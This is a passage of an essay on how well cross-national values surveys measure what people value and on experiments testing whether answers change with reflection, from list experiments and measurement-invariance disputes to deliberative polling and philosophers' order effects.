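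Researchers can estimate such concealment with a list experiment. They show half of a sample a few harmless statements and the other half the same statements plus a sensitive one, then ask each person only how many they agree with. The difference between the two averages estimates the share of people who agree with the sensitive statement, and the interviewer usually can't tell whether a particular person does. An ordinary question about whether homosexuality is justifiable doesn't give respondents this protection.

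Shared errors matter more when the gap between countries is small. In some traditional countries 98 percent of people call God very important, while in some secular countries 3 percent do. If people's leanings follow a bell curve with the same spread in both places, the two averages are almost four standard deviations apart. Translation and response style can't plausibly explain a gap that large, but they could easily explain a gap of 0.3 points between two neighboring countries, even though it would be statistically significant with 1,200 respondents in each.

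### Comparing oneself with the neighbors

A respondent deciding how much a portrait is like her may compare herself with the people around her. A devout woman in a very devout town might consider herself average, while a less devout woman in a secular city might consider herself very religious.

People answering questionnaires may compare themselves with those around them, which can hide differences between cultures. In 2002 the psychologist Steven Heine and three colleagues called this the reference-group effect. Experts on both cultures agreed that East Asians are more collectivistic than North Americans, but standard questionnaires didn't show the difference. When the researchers changed the group people compared themselves with, the expected difference grew. Differences were also larger between people of different cultural backgrounds living in the same country, who had similar neighbors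 to compare themselves with, than between people in different countries. The experts may have shared a stereotype, but the comparison-group experiment doesn't depend on their being right.

This error makes countries look more alike. If people compared themselves only with their compatriots, every country would have the same average, however much the countries' values differed. If each person subtracted half of their national average from their own answer, the measured gap between countries would be half the real one. The effect is probably weaker for the World Values Survey's list of acts than for the portraits, because asking people whether an act is ever justifiable invites such comparisons less than asking what kind of person they are.

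In 2004, the political scientist Gary King and colleagues proposed a remedy called anchoring vignettes, which are short descriptions of imaginary people for everyone to rate on the same scale. They had asked people in China and Mexico how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them. The Chinese reported having more say than the Mexicans, who had recently voted a long-ruling party out of office. The respondents also rated vignettes, including one about a man without clean drinking water who can't vote, feels that nobody in the government cares about the problem, and suffers in silence.

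The method treats a woman who rates her own say at 3 and that of the man who suffers in silence at 2 the same as a woman who rates hers at 5 and his at 4, because both place themselves above him. Many Chinese respondents placed themselves no higher than him. When the researchers compared people by their position relative to the vignettes, the Chinese had less say than the Mexicans.

The method assumes that people rate themselves and the vignettes by the same standard, and that everyone understands the vignettes in the same way. The second assumption is harder to defend for values than for political influence. A vignette about tradition might describe a woman who attends religious services once a month and married outside her faith. People in two cultures could disagree about how traditional she is because they disagree about what tradition requires, and that disagreement is part of what the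 researchers want to measure. Vignettes also don't correct for fear, since someone who is afraid to answer truthfully about himself can still rate the vignettes honestly.

### When a question works differently in two countries

Researchers who have several questions about the same value can check whether the questions work alike everywhere. The usual model for a question is

answer = intercept + loading × value + error

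The intercept is the expected answer of someone whose score on the underlying value is zero. The loading is how much the expected answer rises when that score rises by one unit. Measurement invariance means that the intercept and loading are the same in every group that researchers compare. Comparisons can be badly wrong without it, as in the following example of four imaginary countries.

| Country | Intercept | Loading | Average value | Average answer |
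| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| C | 1 | 0.5 | 4 | 3 |
| D | 1 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |

People in A and B hold the value equally strongly, but their answers differ by a point because the intercepts differ. The question about fighting rising prices, for example, probably has a higher intercept where inflation is high. People in D hold the value more strongly than people in A but give lower answers, because any difference in the value changes answers in D by only half as much.

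An introduction to these tests, *Measurement Invariance of Liberal and Authoritarian Notions of Democracy*, describes three levels of invariance.

| Level | What has to be the same in every country | What researchers can then compare |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Configural | Which questions go with which value | Whether the questions measure the same thing at all |
| Metric | The loadings as well | How the value relates to other things, such as income |
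| Scalar | The intercepts as well | National averages |

To test for invariance, researchers fit the model in each country with no restrictions, then force the loadings to be equal across countries, and then the intercepts. The test fails if either restriction makes the model fit much worse, which often happens when there are many countries. Researchers may then let the loadings or intercepts of a few questions differ, as long as those of at least half the questions for each value stay equal, or use newer methods that tolerate small differences in every question.

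These tests are good at catching a single mistranslated question, because its answers will be out of line with the answers to the others. They can't catch an error that affects every question about a value in the same way. Suppose three questions all have a loading of 1, and fear lowers the answers to each of them by a point in one country. The data will look the same as if people there held the value one unit less strongly. So passing these tests doesn't show that people answered candidly, or that they all compared themselves with the same group.

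### The dispute over emancipative values

Most of the argument about invariance in the World Values Survey concerns indexes by Inglehart and Welzel, especially the Index of Emancipative Values, which Welzel developed from the self-expression axis of the map. It combines twelve questions in four groups:

- Autonomy: whether children should learn independence and imagination, and not obedience.
- Choice: how justifiable divorce, abortion and homosexuality are.
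- Equality: whether men should come before women in education, jobs and politics.
- Voice: how much priority to give to free speech and to people's say in government, at work and in their communities.

In 2016 the political scientists José Alemán and Dwayne Woods used data from 1981 to 2014 to test whether the map's two axes and two newer indexes were comparable between countries. They concluded that most weren't, except among a small number of rich Western countries. Their evidence on emancipative values was thin, as Sokolov points out. It covered four of Welzel's ten cultural zones, and three of those were represented by only one country each.

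In *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence*, Welzel and Inglehart (2015) replied that such tests apply the wrong standard. They agreed that individuals' answers to the twelve questions often correlate only weakly with one another. But the country averages correlate strongly with one another, and also with development, institutions and much else. Welzel and Inglehart therefore argued that researchers should judge an index by what it predicts.

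Their reply relies on the difference between reflective and formative measures. A reflective measure treats the answers as symptoms of one underlying trait, as fever and aches are symptoms of flu, so the answers should rise and fall together. A formative measure is a total that researchers define, such as an index of national health that adds up infant survival and freedom from heart disease, and its parts needn't correlate. Welzel says that two countries can reach the same total through different combinations of parts, and that these combinations are interchangeable if the same outcomes follow. He calls this compositional substitutability.

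The sociologist Maksim Rudnev objected to this idea in *Is measurement invariance just a nonsense?*, and Welzel later replied on Rudnev's blog. Rudnev asks how the importance of children's independence could make up for a lack of tolerance toward homosexuality. A score of 0.5 on the index could mean tolerance, a liking for independent children, or a moderate amount of both. This may not matter to a political scientist predicting which countries will become democracies, but it matters a great deal to anyone who wants to know what people value, because two countries with the same score could disagree about nearly everything in the index.

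#### The part that Sokolov found comparable

Sokolov tested the index in all ten zones with data from 2010 to 2014, and it failed at the configural level, the least demanding of the three. In every zone, at least one question had almost no connection, or a negative one, with the value it was supposed to measure. He also argues that Welzel and Inglehart can't set individuals aside, because in their own theory prosperity changes what individuals want, and those who want more freedom then push for democracy.

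Welzel and Inglehart think that country averages correlate more strongly than individuals' answers because averaging removes the noise. Sokolov's other objection is that errors shared by people in the same country can also strengthen the correlations between averages. If people in some countries are afraid to express liberal opinions, measured support for gender equality and for abortion will both be too low there, so the two will correlate across countries even if the underlying values don't. In a simulation with conditions he considers realistic, such errors doubled the correlation.

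But Sokolov also found that one part of the index, choice, was comparable across all the countries in the survey. He used one of the newer methods, which allows small differences in loadings and intercepts, and he warns that researchers are still working out when to trust it. His explanation for the result is that nearly every traditional society had strict rules about sex, marriage and childbearing, so people everywhere understand a question about divorce. Political liberty and permissive parenting, he says, are more recent and more Western ideas.

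Correcting for measurement error in choice, the part of the index that covers acceptance of abortion, divorce and homosexuality, also changed little. Countries that score higher on choice tend to have fewer people willing to fight for their country, with a correlation of −.50 using the raw averages and −.44 using the corrected ones. Choice alone correlated with a measure of effective democracy at .81, almost as strongly as the whole index did at .83.

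Some of the largest gaps between countries are on abortion, divorce and homosexuality, and this result supports reading them as real differences in how people now judge those subjects. Fear could still explain some of the gaps, since it could lower all three answers together.

#### An effect of the ends of the scale

Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2021), in *Non-invariance?*, offered a new explanation for the failed tests. Questions correlate less when nearly everyone answers near one end of the scale, because the answers have less room to vary together. In the tests, these weaker correlations count as evidence that the questions mean something different.

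An example with two yes-or-no questions shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose that in one country 2 percent of people accept abortion, 20 percent accept divorce, and everyone who accepts abortion also accepts divorce. The two answers fit together as well as these percentages allow, but their correlation is only .29. In a country where 40 percent accept abortion and 60 percent accept divorce, the same pattern gives a correlation of .67. A researcher who looked only at the correlations might conclude that the questions don't belong together in the first country.

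Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2022), in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, answered that statisticians already have methods for this. These methods estimate how strongly the attitudes behind the answers are related, instead of correlating the answers directly. In the example above, they would find a very close relation in both countries. Sokolov used such a method in 2018, so the bunching of answers at the ends of the scale probably doesn't explain all of his results. But no method can extract much information from a question that 98 percent of people answer the same way.

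Meuleman and colleagues also argue that what an index predicts can't show that it is comparable across countries, because correlations between countries are meaningful only if the index is already comparable. If people everywhere were equally tolerant of homosexuality but felt free to say so only in democracies, the index would predict democracy very well without measuring differences in tolerance.

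*Against the Mainstream* (2023), the reply from Welzel's side, repeats that failed invariance tests are an arithmetic artifact when countries' averages differ widely. Zhirkov and Welzel (2024), in *Rethinking Measurement Equivalence in Comparative Political Research*, extend the argument to questions about sexual emancipation and find little sign that people in different countries understand these questions differently. Psychologists are having the same dispute, and *The Mismeasure of Culture* (2025) argues that invariance is rarely an appropriate requirement for comparing cultures.

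Welzel's argument depends on shared shifts being small, or at least unrelated to whatever the index is supposed to predict, and on different ways of reaching the same total being equivalent. The critics' argument depends on failed tests reflecting differences in meaning that are large enough to change a conclusion, which they don't always seem to be. *Measurement Invariance of Liberal and Authoritarian Notions of Democracy* cites work arguing that failed invariance often leaves the ranking of countries correct, and Sokolov quotes another specialist who thinks the tests are too strict.

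On the question of what people value, the critics are more convincing about the index as a whole, because a total that combines attitudes to sex, child-rearing and free speech doesn't describe anybody's values, even if it predicts democracy perfectly. Welzel and his colleagues are more convincing about single subjects where the gaps between countries are very large. If two countries are 5 points apart in their attitude to divorce, they still differ on divorce even if that question fails the test.

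### How much people differ within a country

A real difference between two national averages can be small compared with the differences among people in each country. Ronald Fischer and Shalom Schwartz compared the two kinds of difference in 2011 using three sets of data: teachers and students from 67 countries, representative samples from 19 European countries, and World Values Survey respondents from 62 countries. For most values, well over four-fifths of the variation was among people in the same country. They found more agreement than disagreement between countries about which values matter most, and Knobe later found something similar for philosophical intuitions. Conformity was the only value that looked like a good marker of national culture.

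Suppose a tenth of the variation in some value lies between countries. Take one country a standard deviation above the average for all countries and another a standard deviation below it. A random person from the first will hold the value more strongly than a random person from the second about 68 percent of the time. If the countries didn't differ, it would be 50 percent. Knowing where people live helps predict what they value, but not very much.

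Noise makes the differences between countries look less important than they are, because it adds to the variation among individuals but adds almost nothing to the variation among country averages. If 35 percent of all the variation in answers were noise, countries would account for about 15 percent of the remaining variation instead of 10. Differences between countries are also hidden when people judge themselves against their neighbors, while translation problems and fear of answering honestly can create false differences. Nobody knows exactly how large these errors are in total, but they would have to be enormous for countries to account for most of the variation in Schwartz's values. Countries can differ much more on religion and sexual morality. When 98 percent of people in one country give an answer that 3 percent give in another, nearly all of the disagreement is between the countries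 rather than within them.

Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) also found large differences within countries. For *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, they recruited over 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore to help specify what language models should learn about each culture's values, and had them fill in the 21 portraits. On average, demographic groups within a culture, such as the young and the old, differed by 0.306 points on a value, compared with 0.354 between whole cultures.

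The two figures are closer than they would be with a larger sample. Small groups differ more by chance, and each culture had fewer than about 200 participants to divide into groups. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.9, two groups of 30 people from the same population will differ by about 0.19 points on average, and two groups of 175 by about 0.08. China, Japan and South Korea also share a Confucian heritage, so cultures from further apart would probably differ more. Commercial vendors recruited the participants, who all had to know something about language models, so they may be more alike across countries than the general populations are.

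### From general priorities to particular cases

Yao and colleagues also tested whether a questionnaire shows which value a person will put first in a concrete case. Participants chose realistic questions about conflicting values, on subjects such as family and work. For each question, they picked the values that mattered, ranked them, and wrote an answer. The researchers compared these situated judgments with the order of values in the same person's questionnaire.

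A participant's own questionnaire answers put two values in the right order about 53 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Other people's answers did worse, especially if their values were very different from the participant's. So a person's own answers to the portraits contain some information about her priorities in concrete cases, but very little.

A language model, GPT-5.4, matched each value that participants chose to one of Schwartz's ten values, and its mistakes would push the result toward 50 percent. But they are unlikely to explain most of why the result is so close to that. If the mistakes had made half of the comparisons random, the true figure would be only 56 percent. For the true figure to be 60 percent, they would have had to randomize 70 percent of the comparisons.

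The design of the test lowered the figure in another way. For each question, the researchers compared the value a participant ranked first only with the other values she had picked. If a woman rates kindness far above power on the questionnaire, and then never picks power when she thinks about her parents or her job, the questionnaire has described her correctly, but this doesn't count in its favor. The test covers only choices between values she considers relevant, on questions the researchers selected because reasonable people could answer them differently. These choices are the hardest to predict, and also the ones where it matters most which value comes first.

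The participants' rankings may also be unstable. They worked on different questions in each round, so the study can't show how often they would have repeated a ranking. If rankings change from week to week, no questionnaire can predict them. Some evidence suggests the rankings weren't arbitrary. Another language model judged 95 percent of participants' written answers consistent with their ranked values, but only 85 percent after the researchers secretly swapped the top two values.

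Much of the mismatch probably arises because people weigh values differently on different subjects. On questions about law, rights and social justice, participants gave conformity a weight of 0.201 and self-direction 0.153 (the weights of all ten values add up to 1). On questions about personal life choices, they gave conformity 0.115 and self-direction 0.361. Each person's questionnaire yields only one ranking of these two values, so someone who follows the average pattern will depart from that ranking on one of the two subjects.

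A respondent who thinks that people should obey the law and that they should choose their own careers needn't be confused or inconsistent. A portrait of someone who follows rules doesn't specify which rules, so she has to average over situations that she would treat differently if she considered each one separately.

People can also agree about a case for different reasons. One participant from Singapore and one from China both wanted to hold media companies responsible for spreading misinformation. The participant from Singapore cared about accuracy, and the one from China cared about public safety and social order. They would probably disagree about a true report that was likely to start a riot.

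Yao and colleagues compared the rankings and found that priorities were most similar among people from the same culture judging cases on the same subject. Priorities were less similar when the cultures differed, and less similar still when the subjects differed, even within one culture. In these four countries, a case's subject made more difference to which values people put first than where they came from.

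## What happens to answers when people reflect

To learn whether people would stand by their survey answers, researchers have to get them to reflect and then ask again. Psychologists and economists have done this in short experiments by asking people for their reasons or showing them that their judgments conflict. Political scientists have brought hundreds of strangers together to talk for a weekend.

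### Asking people for their reasons

Few people have to explain why equality or helpfulness is good. Maio and Olson (1998), in *Values as truisms*, suggested that values are therefore cultural truisms, meaning beliefs that most people in a society share and rarely question. A person can be very sure of a truism but have little to say in its defense, because she has never needed to defend it. In *Values with Greg Maio*, an interview on the Opinion Science podcast, Maio adds that people often agree on equality as an abstract principle but disagree about how to achieve it and where it matters.

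If people lack reasons for their values, having to look for some should make those values less stable. In the first of Maio and Olson's three experiments, participants who analyzed their reasons for particular values changed how they rated them. In the second, this happened only when the researchers hadn't given participants supporting reasons. The third found the effect in people with a range of personal characteristics. So some answers to values surveys would probably change if respondents thought about their reasons, even if they learned no new facts.

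The new ratings weren't necessarily better. Among high self-monitors, people who adjust their behavior to fit the company they are in, the new ratings predicted attitudes to related issues less well than the old ones did. If analyzing reasons helped people find out what they really cared about, they should have predicted those attitudes at least as well. High self-monitors might write down reasons that sound respectable and then change their ratings to match.

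Having reasons for a value also makes it harder to change. In *The vulnerability of values to attack*, Bernard, Maio and Olson (2003) had some participants prepare a defense of equality before reading a message that attacked it. The message persuaded them less than it persuaded people who had not prepared. But they had practiced defending only one side, and a person who spent the same time preparing to defend hierarchy might have become just as hard to persuade.

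### Principles that people accept and then break

Reflection might also bring people's choices into line with general principles they accept. Economists have argued about one such principle since the 1950s. Suppose a person makes the two choices below, and someone then draws one of 100 numbered tickets to determine what she wins.

| | Tickets 1–5 | Tickets 6–25 | Tickets 26–100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
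| First choice, safer option | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| First choice, riskier option | $0 | $15 | $10 |
| Second choice, safer option | $10 | $10 | $0 |
| Second choice, riskier option | $0 | $15 | $0 |

Some people pick the safer option in the first choice and the riskier one in the second. This violates the sure-thing principle, which the statistician Leonard Savage made part of his theory of rational choice. In each choice, tickets 26 to 100 pay the same under both options, so Savage thought people should ignore them, and without them the two choices are identical. The economist Maurice Allais thought the pattern was reasonable, since the safer option guarantees a prize only in the first choice. When Allais gave Savage choices like these in 1952, Savage broke his own principle. He later changed his answer and concluded that he had corrected a mistake.

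In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested whether other people would do the same. They gave 29 people such choices, showed each person an argument against their choice, and let them choose again. Breaking the principle was still the most common pattern. Because the sample was small and no money was at stake, experimenters in Osnabrück, Germany, later repeated the test with 147 people and real payments. Of the 60 who had broken the principle, 32 switched to following it after reading Savage's argument, while 33 of the 87 who had followed it switched to breaking it after reading Allais's.

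Although 44 percent of the participants switched, the number who followed the principle only went from 87 to 86, so the totals alone could make it look as if the arguments had no effect. Each participant had read only the argument against her own choice, and more of them might have reached the same conclusion if they had read both.

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) first found out which principles people wanted to follow. In sessions of about an hour, they explained six principles to 110 people, mostly students. One was transitivity, which says that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. Another was independence, which is closely related to the sure-thing principle and says that mixing the same third lottery into two lotteries shouldn't change which one a person prefers.

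For each principle, participants could have a choice made for them according to the principle or make the choice themselves, and about 85 percent opted for the principle. Only about 10 percent accepted the opposite rules, such as choosing C over A after choosing A over B and B over C, so people weren't just agreeing to whatever the researchers offered. But when participants later chose between lotteries, those who had accepted a principle broke it about as often as those who hadn't. Nielsen and Rehbeck then showed participants each conflict between their choices and a principle they had accepted, and let them change their choices, drop the principle, or do nothing.

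| Rule the person had accepted | Changed choices to fit the rule | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whoever picks A from A, B and C also picks A from A and B | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Independence | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| All six principles | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| The opposites of all six | 20% | 35% | 33% |

In the few remaining cases, people changed both the rule and their choices, or made new choices that still broke the rule. People may have left some conflicts alone because they were tired. In a version where it cost a dollar to turn down a principle, participants left 33 percent of conflicts alone at their first opportunity and 65 percent at their last.

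Savage was therefore not unusual in wanting to correct himself, but the evidence is much weaker for complicated principles than for simple ones. In an online version, 500 people changed their choices to fit independence in 31 percent of conflicts, and changed them to fit its opposite equally often. People who did badly on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers were more likely to change their choices to fit independence (36 percent) than to drop it (17 percent), while people who did well were about equally likely to do either. If independence appealed to people because they had thought it through, we would expect the people who did well on the test to be the ones who favored it.

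In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalyzed the data and repeated part of the experiment with 451 people. They agree that people want to follow all six principles, but found that people treat violations as mistakes only for transitivity and the rule in the first row of the table. They suggest that people may not recognize a violation of a more demanding principle even when someone points it out. According to *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026), only a handful of experiments since 2010 have tested whether people regard such violations as mistakes.

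These results suggest that a woman who puts security above tradition, tradition above freedom, and freedom above security would probably want to fix this inconsistency once she noticed it. She could do so by reversing any one of the three rankings, but each reversal would put a different value first, so she would need a reason other than consistency to choose among them.

### When a case defeats a principle

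In the lottery experiments, people who resolved a conflict mostly kept the principle and changed their choices. A moral case can lead people to change the principle instead. *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision* (Horne, Powell and Hummel, 2015) used a case in which someone could save five dying patients by killing one person and taking his organs. Almost everybody thinks this would be wrong, but most people also agree that in matters of life and death one should "always take whatever means necessary to save the most lives", which seems to require the killing.

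In the first experiment, 195 people judged six short stories online. The last story was the transplant case for one group and a story with no moral content for the other. Everyone then rated their agreement with the principle by moving a marker along an unnumbered line, which made it hard to remember and repeat an answer. About six hours later, 67 of them rated it again. Among these 67, the transplant group agreed with the principle less than the other group did, by 0.79 standard deviations at first and 0.59 after the delay.

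In a second experiment, some people didn't rate the principle until the six hours had passed. If we picked one of them at random from each group, the person who had read the transplant case would agree with the principle less than the other person about 67 percent of the time. If the case had no effect, this would happen 50 percent of the time. So reading the case seems to have affected people's views even when nobody asked about the principle while the case was fresh in their minds.

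Horne and colleagues describe this as belief revision. It is also an order effect, but the transplant case gave people a relevant reason to think again, because the means the principle allows include killing an innocent person.

The change may still be smaller than it looks. Horne and colleagues acknowledge that some people might not have thought of such killings when they read "whatever means necessary". For them, the case may have clarified the question without changing their values. About two-thirds of the participants also did not return for the second rating, though their first ratings didn't differ reliably from those of people who did.

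Values surveys don't include the cases that test a general goal. If one story can lower people's agreement with saving the most lives, a story about a cruel tradition could plausibly make a respondent rate himself as less like someone who follows tradition. A story about a tradition that holds a grieving family together might have the opposite effect. His considered values would have to take both stories and many others into account.

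### A weekend in Dallas

Deliberative polling gives people much more time and lets them hear from others who disagree. Researchers first survey a random sample of the public. They bring the participants together, give them a briefing with arguments for and against each proposal, and put them into small groups with a moderator. The groups question experts who hold opposing views. At the end, participants answer the same questions again in private, and nobody asks them to agree on anything.

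*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) reports on a deliberative poll called America in One Room. In September 2019, 526 registered voters from around the United States spent a long weekend in Dallas discussing 47 proposals on immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. A control group of 844 people answered essentially the same questions as the participants at about the same times, but received no briefing and did not take part in any discussions.

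On 26 of the proposals, many Democrats and Republicans had started at opposite ends of a scale from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favor). This table gives the average answers for five of these proposals, before and after the weekend.

| Proposal | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.30, then 2.39 | 7.05, then 4.72 | 3.75, then 2.33 |
| Keep protecting immigrants brought illegally as children | 8.74, then 9.25 | 4.64, then 6.11 | 4.10, then 3.14 |
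| Raise the minimum wage to $15 an hour | 8.31, then 6.34 | 3.26, then 2.57 | 5.05, then 3.77 |
| Give every newborn a government savings bond | 6.82, then 3.51 | 2.68, then 1.35 | 4.14, then 2.16 |
| Adopt a Green New Deal | 8.1, then 7.94 | 3.5, then 2.96 | 4.59, then 4.98 |

The parties moved closer on 22 of the 26 proposals, while the control group hardly changed. The average gap between the parties across all 26 fell from 3.9 points to 3.0, which is a large change for a single weekend, but more than three-quarters of the disagreement remained. The gap shrank by about a third on immigration and by only 9 percent on the environment. The parties moved significantly closer on only five of the 21 proposals that had divided them less sharply.

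People who started at 0 or 10 became more moderate on average on every one of the 26 proposals. Some of this would have happened without any discussion, because someone who has answered 10 can't go higher, so any noise in her next answer will lower it. But people in the control group who started at the extremes moved significantly less, so noise can't explain the whole change. Participants also came to like the other party better. On a warmth scale, Democrats' average rating of Republicans rose from about 19 to 33, and Republicans' rating of Democrats rose from 20 to 35.

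Critics can object that people willing to travel to Dallas and argue about politics are probably more open to changing their minds than people who would rather stay at home. Inviting a representative sample doesn't remove this problem, because some people decline. The control group doesn't remove it either, because its members only had to fill in questionnaires. The result shows how people willing to deliberate respond to deliberation, and those who would refuse might respond differently.

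The briefing materials could also have biased the results, because somebody had to choose which arguments to include. Experts with opposing views and a nonpartisan committee checked the materials, and more than 90 percent of participants strongly disagreed that their moderator had tried to influence them. Opinion moved markedly toward sympathy for immigrants, which might make a critic suspicious, but a general left-wing slant wouldn't explain why Democrats turned against the savings bonds and became less supportive of the higher minimum wage.

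The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that discussion tends to make people more extreme. When most members of a group lean the same way, they hear mainly arguments for that side, and they also compare themselves with one another. Fishkin and colleagues answer that they prevented this by mixing people at random, presenting both sides and keeping the final answers private. If they are right, the same voters might have moved further apart if they had spent the weekend with members of their own party. Whether reflection brings people closer together could therefore depend on who they reflect with.

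Discussion seems to be an important part of deliberative polling. Fishkin and colleagues cite earlier polls in which researchers separated the parts of the method, and people who only received information changed their opinions little or not at all.

### Agreement about policies and agreement about values

Most of the proposals in Dallas were means to other ends. Democrats worried about the cost of some proposals given the national debt, and about setting one minimum wage for places with very different economies. A Democrat who turned against the savings bonds because of their cost could still have cared as much about poor children as before. Republicans who became more willing to admit refugees may have learned something about refugees or come to care more about them, and we can't tell which from the questionnaire.

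Fishkin and colleagues say that some of the changes also faded in later surveys, but that voting intentions still differed dramatically between participants and the control group more than a year later. PolicyEd (2022), an educational site of the Hoover Institution, says participants ultimately went back to their old views. Even if they did, their old views weren't necessarily the more considered ones. They might have forgotten what they had learned, or gone home to friends and news programs that reminded them of only one side. Or they might have thought further and found that the arguments from Dallas didn't hold up.

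The important question for values surveys is whether reflection would narrow the gaps between countries and between religions, and deliberation between two American parties is only indirect evidence about that. Fishkin and colleagues also report that after a deliberative poll in Northern Ireland, Protestants and Catholics each saw the other community as more trustworthy and more open to reason. That is encouraging, but more trust doesn't necessarily mean closer values. A Protestant can decide that her Catholic neighbors are reasonable and still disagree with them about abortion or the authority of the Church.

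The American result doesn't show whether reflection would narrow the gaps between countries either. Democrats and Republicans live under the same government, and some of their disagreements are about what a law would cost or whether it would work, which a briefing can help with. When people in one country say that God is very important in their lives and people in another say the opposite, it is harder to think of a briefing that both would accept as balanced. The gap could narrow if it rests on ignorance of how the others live, or widen if each side thought more carefully about what its starting beliefs imply.

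### Telling reflection from persuasion

Pollsters can change many people's answers in a few seconds by giving them a counterargument. In March 2017, an American poll asked whether all private health plans should have to cover maternity care. Interviewers then told supporters that some people would have to pay for benefits they didn't use, and told opponents that without the rule such coverage could become unaffordable for people who needed it. 28 percent of supporters and 43 percent of opponents abandoned their position, counting those who became unsure. Across 287 counterarguments of this kind that American pollsters used between 1973 and 2018, an average of 38 percent of people gave up their first answer, with a range of 2 to 86 percent.

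These people may have learned something relevant, but each heard an argument chosen to oppose what she had just said. Switching was also more common when interviewers had already tried other counterarguments, so persistence may have played a part. We can reasonably say that the arguments informed someone, rather than just persuaded her, if she would reach the same view whichever side she heard first. If her view depends on who spoke last, another speaker might persuade her back. In the Osnabrück experiment, each side's argument persuaded many of its readers.

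The same test applies to discussions run by software. Fishkin and colleagues describe online deliberation in which an automated moderator runs small groups by video, so that far more people can take part. Such a moderator can help people reflect by making sure everyone speaks and the group covers both sides. If a language model instead argues with a participant and she changes her mind, researchers would need to know whether the same model, instructed to defend her original view, could have made her more certain of it.

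### Philosophers told to reflect

Professional philosophers have more practice than most people at thinking about moral cases, so the order and wording of the cases might sway them less. Schwitzgebel and Cushman, in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each participant judged two cases in which a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. In the Switch case, someone can divert the boxcar to a track where it will kill one person. In the Push case, someone can save the five by pushing a man in front of the boxcar. Some participants saw a version of the Push case in which a lever drops the man through a trapdoor.

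Half of the participants were told to reflect before answering. They were asked to think of arguments on both sides, consider other versions of the case and other ways of describing it, and wait at least fifteen seconds. They took about twice as long as the others, typically 98 seconds on the first case compared with 49.

Among all participants, 24 percent rated Switch and Push as equally good or bad when Switch came first, and 45 percent did when Push came first. The order affected philosophers about as much as other participants, and instructions to reflect didn't reduce the effect. The results were similar for problems modeled on Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem. Among philosophers, 79 percent chose the gamble when the options described deaths, and 32 percent did when the options described lives saved. Among other participants, the figures were 83 and 43 percent.

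Of the participants told to reflect, 39 percent rated the two boxcar cases equally, compared with 54 percent of the other participants. Those told to reflect had thought enough to reach different judgments on average, but the order of the cases influenced them as much as it influenced the others.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman also checked whether some philosophers were immune to the order effect. Forty percent said that they already had a stable opinion about such cases, and 20 percent claimed expertise on them, but neither group was less affected than other philosophers. Among professors who specialized in ethics, 26 percent rated the two cases equally when Switch came first and 56 percent when it came second. Comparisons between such small groups are uncertain, but there is no sign in them that years of work on moral questions protect people from the effect. According to Daily Nous' *Intuitive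 Expertise in Moral Judgments*, later research has confirmed that order influences philosophers' judgments.

People's views about general principles may change less easily than their judgments about cases. In an earlier experiment, which Schwitzgebel and Cushman published in 2012, 62 percent of philosophers accepted the doctrine of double effect when they saw the cases in one order, and 46 percent did in the other. This doctrine says that using someone's death as a means is worse than causing it as a side effect. In the second experiment, the order made almost no difference (59 and 62 percent). But philosophers' views about another principle, about harm done face to face, did depend on whether they had read about the push or the trapdoor.

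Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiment shows that training doesn't prevent the order of cases from affecting a philosopher's first judgment. They found this surprising, and say they are still inclined to think that sufficiently expert people wouldn't be much swayed. Their participants gave quick ratings of cases that philosophers designed to be difficult. A philosopher who has written a book on killing might rate Switch a point higher after reading about Push and still defend the same theory in print. The experiment doesn't show what she would conclude if someone told her about the effect and gave her a month to correct for it.

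### Minutes, weekends and years

In Dallas, participants discussed each of the five subjects in a small group and again with experts, in sessions of 90 minutes. With one session of each kind per subject, they spent 15 hours on 47 proposals, or about 19 minutes on each. Those 15 hours were by far the longest period of reflection among the experiments whose length is known, but the man in the earlier example who thought criminals should suffer had a year to think about punishment alone.

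The Dallas results cover only one weekend, so they also can't show where further reflection would lead. If each additional weekend removed the same share of the remaining gap between the parties as the first did, the average gap would fall from 3.9 points to about 0.3 after ten weekends, and the parties would nearly agree. But if the first weekend had already covered all the arguments that could change anyone's mind, the gap would stay at 3.0 however long they talked. It could also grow again if people cleared up their disagreements about costs and consequences and then discovered that they wanted different things.

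With more time, people could also reflect in ways that these experiments left out. They could check whether the facts in a briefing were true, live for a while among people whose values they reject, or act on their new views and see whether they regretted it. They may also find an argument weak months after it convinced them, or be troubled years later by one they first dismissed.

Researchers could learn more by following people from several countries and religions for at least a year. They could give everyone the same evidence and arguments but randomize the order for each person, and ask regularly about both policies and basic values. If people who started with similar values ended up far apart because of the order, their conclusions would depend heavily on chance. If people from different countries moved closer together whatever the order, that would be much better evidence that some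 of the differences in values surveys would disappear on reflection.

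## Whether a person has one set of considered values

The idea of considered values rests on the assumption that careful reflection would lead a person to one particular set of values. If her conclusions would depend on the order in which she heard the arguments, then the question of what she would value on reflection has no single right answer for a survey to find.

Mina, a hypothetical 34-year-old, is an only child who lives near her widowed father. His Parkinson's disease is getting worse. A company has offered her the job she has wanted since university, in a city a ten-hour flight away. She believes that children owe their parents care, and also that people should choose their own lives. On a values survey, she rates family duty and self-direction about equally, and the one she rates slightly higher changes from month to month.

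### What the theories add to a person

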